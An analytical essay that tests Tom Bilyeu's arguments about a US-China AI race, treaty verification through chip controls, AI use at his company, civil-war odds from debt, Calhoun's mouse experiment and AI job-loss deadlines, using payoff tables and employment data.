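This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Bilyeu gave no payoffs, but these invented numbers fit his argument. Each cell lists the US payoff first and China's second.

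| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps its word and pauses, the US gets 3 by pausing and 4 by building. If China cheats and builds, the US gets 0 by pausing and 1 by building. Building is better for the US either way, and China faces the same choice, so both build and get 1 each, though they would each get 3 if both paused.

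The 4 for winning alone assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, doubts that. "Nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control," he said in Greenberg's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview. Suppose that building, by one country or both, carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe worth −10 to each of them. A country that builds alone can then expect

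0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−10) = 2.6,

which is less than the 3 it would get from a shared pause. The whole table changes:

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| **US builds** | 2.6, −1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

If one side builds, the other's best reply is still to build, so suspicion alone could start a race. But neither side now has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its players most need a way to reassure each other.

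The result depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. If catastrophe has a payoff of −10, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk passes about 7%. At a risk of 1%, the payoff would have to be worse than −96. That isn't an absurd figure for human extinction when the gap between winning and losing the race is only 4, but anyone who thinks the risk is negligible will still see a prisoner's dilemma.

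Bilyeu said a country with a big enough lead in AI might break other countries' encryption, empty their bank accounts, take over their power grids and even interfere with their nuclear weapons. If there is "an even 10% chance" of that, he argued, no country can let another one win. By the same reasoning, no country should build a superintelligence that had a 10% chance of killing everyone, so the argument can't settle by itself whether to race. Bilyeu could reply that if the US paused alone, China would go ahead and the danger would remain. That is a good objection to pausing alone, but not to an agreement that both countries keep.

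### Could each side check on the other?

Bilyeu assumes that each country could cheat without the other knowing. Bourgon thinks inspectors and monitoring equipment in data centres could already catch a lot of cheating, though these simple methods would also disrupt permitted work. The longer-term plan is to build the checks into AI chips. A chip could report its location and stop working unless it renewed a licence every month or so. Bourgon says most of the technology exists, and that the main thing missing is hardware its owner can't tamper with. Engineers are working on sealed enclosures that would destroy the chip if someone opened them.

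The checks would not have to be perfect. Suppose, in the first table, that the only penalty for getting caught cheating is that the agreement ends, so both countries go back to building and get 1. Cheating then yields 4 if it goes undetected and 1 if it is caught, so on average it beats the 3 from honesty only when the chance of getting caught is below one in three.

The two countries would also face this choice repeatedly. If one cheats and the other then builds in every later round, the cheat gains one point at first and loses two in each round after that. Honesty is the better strategy as long as the chance of another round is always greater than one in three.

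Bilyeu's case is strongest if a country can cheat and win before anyone notices, because both calculations then fail. He suggested that an AI able to improve itself might make 20,000 years of progress in a night, so a lead of one day would decide everything and an inspector's report would come too late. But he also said that the two countries would be fine if they stayed evenly matched, as with nuclear weapons. Rivals are never matched to the day, so if a one-day lead is decisive, racing doesn't make anyone safe either. He was also unsure that progress would be so fast. He said that using AI had tempered his expectations, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun might be right that it would never understand physics.

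His comparison with nuclear weapons does not support a 0% chance either. More countries have them than Bourgon would like, but treaties and inspections have helped limit their spread. Bourgon also pointed out that tens of thousands of people could genetically engineer human embryos, but very few try because scientists ostracise those who do.

Bourgon would begin with small agreements. The US and China have already agreed to keep AI out of decisions to fire nuclear weapons. They could next agree not to make models with dangerous hacking abilities publicly downloadable, which would be easy to check because such releases are public. He admitted that the political will for a full treaty isn't there, that MIRI's technical governance team has only six people, and that there may not be 10 or 20 years to build up to one. So a verified agreement looks difficult and may come too late, which is a weaker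 claim than Bilyeu's.

### How Impact Theory uses AI

Bilyeu thinks he can't stop AI, so he would "much rather be at the front end of it". He said he uses it every day, including Christmas, and that everyone at Impact Theory must find a way to make part of their job easier with AI. The figures that follow are his own, from June 2025.

Bilyeu estimated that AI did "maybe 40%" of the work on a task and left the hardest part, at the end, to a person. The company had not fired anyone to replace them with AI, but when someone left or lost their job for other reasons, it tried to give the work to a colleague with AI tools. If AI really takes 40% off everyone's workload, three people can do the work of five, though one person can't quite do the work of two.

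AI saved the most labor on the video game. Making a new character used to take about ten people three months, though not full time. With AI, one person could do it in a day, as long as the character had a roughly human shape. Bilyeu put the quality at 80% of what specialists would produce. He also guessed that AI had multiplied the studio's output by four. That is a much smaller gain than for characters, which makes sense because a game needs much more than characters, and the slower steps delay the rest.

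His experience is also an argument against rushing. He said he could have saved "millions of dollars" on artwork if he had started the game two years later. He avoids the newest tools for a similar reason and prefers ones that already save him time.

Bilyeu's advice online was bolder than his practice. In an Instagram post he had described a five-member "AI department" that works around the clock for a fraction of one employee's cost. When the Next Wave hosts asked about it, he said he didn't trust AI agents enough to let them work on their own. Instead, he had a set of custom versions of ChatGPT, each with its own instructions and examples. One wrote opening hooks, another did research and another helped with scripts. He had given them more than 160 pages of transcripts so they could imitate his voice, along with a list of shared "memories" and an instruction to simulate consciousness.

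He uses these tools to write his deep dives. While working on one, he asked ChatGPT for a shocking fact about Vlad the Impaler, then pasted the answer into Grok, a rival chatbot, and asked whether it was true. This is better than not checking, but two chatbots can easily repeat the same mistake if it is common online. Asking for shocking facts also makes mistakes more likely, since false stories are often more striking than true ones.

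"Learn to use AI" is sound advice for one person or company but a less convincing answer to mass unemployment. Metacast's *Trump’s Tariffs, AI Takeover, Bitcoin, 2yrs Left*, the listing for Bilyeu's appearance on the Mark Moss Show, advertises an explanation of what separates "the 2% who adapt from the 98% who get left behind". If those proportions were right, the advice would do nothing for most people. Part of its benefit also comes from being ahead of others, which not everyone can be.

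### Debt and civil war

Bilyeu expects AI to widen the inequality he already blames on government debt. He thinks this will deepen political division and lead to more violence. He told the Next Wave hosts that the US had about a 50% chance of civil war, based on "the math". His evidence was that only 2% of countries with debt of 130% of GDP had "avoided revolution or civil war". He put US debt at 121% or 122%.

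Bilyeu named no source, but the figure closely matches a count by Hirschmann Capital, a fund that invests in gold-mining shares. Hirschmann found that debt had passed 130% of GDP in 52 countries since 1800 and that all but one had defaulted, a finding Palmer (2020) repeated in *This Happened in 51 Out of 52 Countries*, a marketing letter for the financial publisher Stansberry Research. One in 52 is about 2%. If Bilyeu's figure comes from this count, he or someone he relied on changed "defaults" to "revolutions and civil wars".

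That changes the meaning, because Hirschmann counts devaluation and high inflation as default, as well as missed payments. No civil war followed the US inflation of 1980, which manager Brian Hirschmann describes as "effectively defaulting" in the fund's letter for 2025, reprinted as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Precious Metal Bets Boost Hirschmann Capital To 175% Return In 2025*.

The count has problems even as a statistic about defaults. It has no time limit, so a default decades later could count. By 2025 Hirschmann had also lowered the threshold to 120%, moved the starting date to 1825 and left out countries that are owed more than they owe. The last change removed Japan, the only exception in 2020, and the record became 55 out of 55. The fund also has a financial interest in the result, because fear of a debt crisis tends to raise the price of gold.

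The 50% estimate must have come from somewhere else. Ray Dalio, the hedge fund founder whom Bilyeu interviewed in 2019, is a possible influence. In Next Big Idea Club's *Why Ray Dalio Thinks We May Be Headed for Civil War*, the interviewer cites Dalio's estimate of a 30% chance of civil war within a decade, which followed a study of 500 years of history. *Billionaire investor Ray Dalio warns U.S. is ‘on the brink’* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Dalio had raised his estimate to 35–40% by May 2024. Both estimates are one investor's judgements, and Bilyeu's figure is higher than either.

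Even without these numbers, AI could increase inequality, and inequality could lead to violence. Bilyeu also predicted "pockets of violence" within about seven years around people who reject close connections between humans and AI. He worries that he could be a target because he openly looks forward to people merging with technology. His comic Neon Future is about the same conflict.

### The mouse experiment and the meaning crisis

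Bilyeu also fears what will happen if AI goes well. He argues that if it makes energy almost free, robots will be almost free too, and nobody will have to work for anything. He expects this to cause a crisis of meaning, because he thinks people need to struggle towards something that matters. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of inequality, because people who are getting poorer have plenty to struggle against. The two crises would have to come at different times or affect different people.

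His main evidence is an experiment with mice. As he tells it, a scientist gave a colony unlimited food and plenty of space. The mice thrived until they reached a tipping point, then attacked each other, stopped breeding and died out, because they had nothing to strive for.

The scientist was John Calhoun of the US National Institute of Mental Health, who described the experiment in a 1973 paper, *Death Squared*. In July 1968 he put four pairs of mice in a pen about 2.7 metres square, with unlimited food and water, no predators and nesting space for 3,840. The population doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620 on day 315, then grew much more slowly to a peak of about 2,200. Mothers neglected or attacked their young, and some males withdrew and did little but eat, sleep and groom themselves. After about day 600 no newborn survived, and the colony slowly died out.

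Bilyeu has the outline right, and there were empty nests at the end, but "plenty of space" is misleading. At the peak there were about 300 mice for every square metre of floor. Calhoun blamed crowding, particularly the social effects of having far more adults than the colony had roles for. None of the mice could leave, so young ones that could not find a place of their own had to stay.

The timing supports Calhoun. Life was equally easy throughout, yet the colony grew fast while it was small and got into trouble as it filled up. Ease may do its damage slowly, over generations. To find out, someone would have to compare this colony with one that had free food and plenty of room, and with a crowded one that had to work for its food. Without those comparisons, the experiment is poor evidence that comfort destroys even a mouse society.

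Bilyeu's other examples are trees that fall over because they grew without wind, immune systems that weaken without germs, and rich children who "implode". These illustrate the idea but don't test it. Retired people are a closer comparison, since millions of them don't have to work and many seem to find enough to do. But most of them used to work, so they may not be a good guide to a world where nobody ever had a job.

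One of his remedies is having children, which he called doing "a hard thing in service of somebody other than yourself". Another is virtual worlds with challenges of exactly the right difficulty for each person, which he thinks could exist in 50 to 100 years. He suspects that advanced alien civilisations have gone quiet because they preferred such worlds to space travel. He owns a game studio, so he has an interest in this idea. The idea also weakens his prediction, because if people can find meaning in designed challenges, they don't need hardship that threatens their survival.

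He returned to the subject on Josh Trent's podcast. According to the episode's description on the podcast site VoiceRank, humanity will split into three groups after AI takes away its purpose, with "one decade to decide" between them. These may be the groups he described on Next Wave: people who live in virtual worlds, people who add technology to their bodies and people who reject it.

### The deadlines

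A decade is long compared with Bilyeu's other forecasts. In June 2025 he released a deep dive called "You Have 2 Years Left Before Everything Gets Rewritten". He later told the broadcaster Will Cain that AI would destroy the economy within 900 days, according to Fox News Radio's *Tom Bilyeu Warns AI Could Crash the Economy in 900 Days*. That interview had been released by January 10, 2026, which puts the deadline in late June 2028.

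Bilyeu seems to have based the 900 days on his interview with Mostaque, which Impact Theory released in September 2025. In it, Mostaque talked about the next 1,000 days, and about 885 of them were left by early January.

| Forecast | Made | Runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Mostaque's three years | July 2023 | July 2026 |
| Bilyeu's two years | June 2025 | June 2027 |
| Mostaque's 1,000 days | September 2025 | June 2028 |
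| Bilyeu's 900 days | by January 10, 2026 | late June 2028 |
| Bilyeu's seven years, for violence over AI | June 2025 | about mid-2032 |

Fox repeated the Cain interview on August 14, 2026, under the title *How AI Could Crash the Economy Within the Next Two Years*. The new title fits the original deadline, which was then about 680 days away. But the description still read "within 900 days", so a listener counting from the repeat would put the deadline in January 2029.

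Only Mostaque's first deadline has passed, and the economy had not broken down by then. The later predictions are hard to test because "rewritten" and "destroy" could mean many things. It helps to separate what AI can do from what has happened to jobs.

Bilyeu's sense of how fast AI is improving looks accurate. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times as high. That increase makes Bilyeu's 2025 account of AI as a helper that can't finish a job look dated. The best agent still fell short on most projects, however, and many jobs involve more than a series of separate projects.

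The jobs data show a much slower change. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in November 2026, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or very roughly 16,000 a month, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs, for a net gain of about 3.7 million.

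The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. Such a gap would appear if many employers did what Bilyeu described at Impact Theory and didn't replace people who left. It would also be easy to miss, because companies don't announce decisions not to hire. But the decline began when few companies had done much with AI, so other causes probably explain part of it. For the 900-day forecast to come true, the damage would have to become far worse and spread well beyond office work in the next year and a half.

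Bilyeu may have become a little less gloomy since he spoke to Cain. According to Summify's *The Tom Bilyeu Show LIVE* (2026), an automated summary of his May 22 broadcast, he thought AI might raise productivity so much that one partner in a couple could stop working, though the change could leave many people behind. Couples would benefit only if the gains reached them as higher pay or lower prices, and his own forecast of inequality is a reason to doubt that. He also warned of a possible economic collapse, according to the same summary, but the signs he pointed to were in the bond markets.
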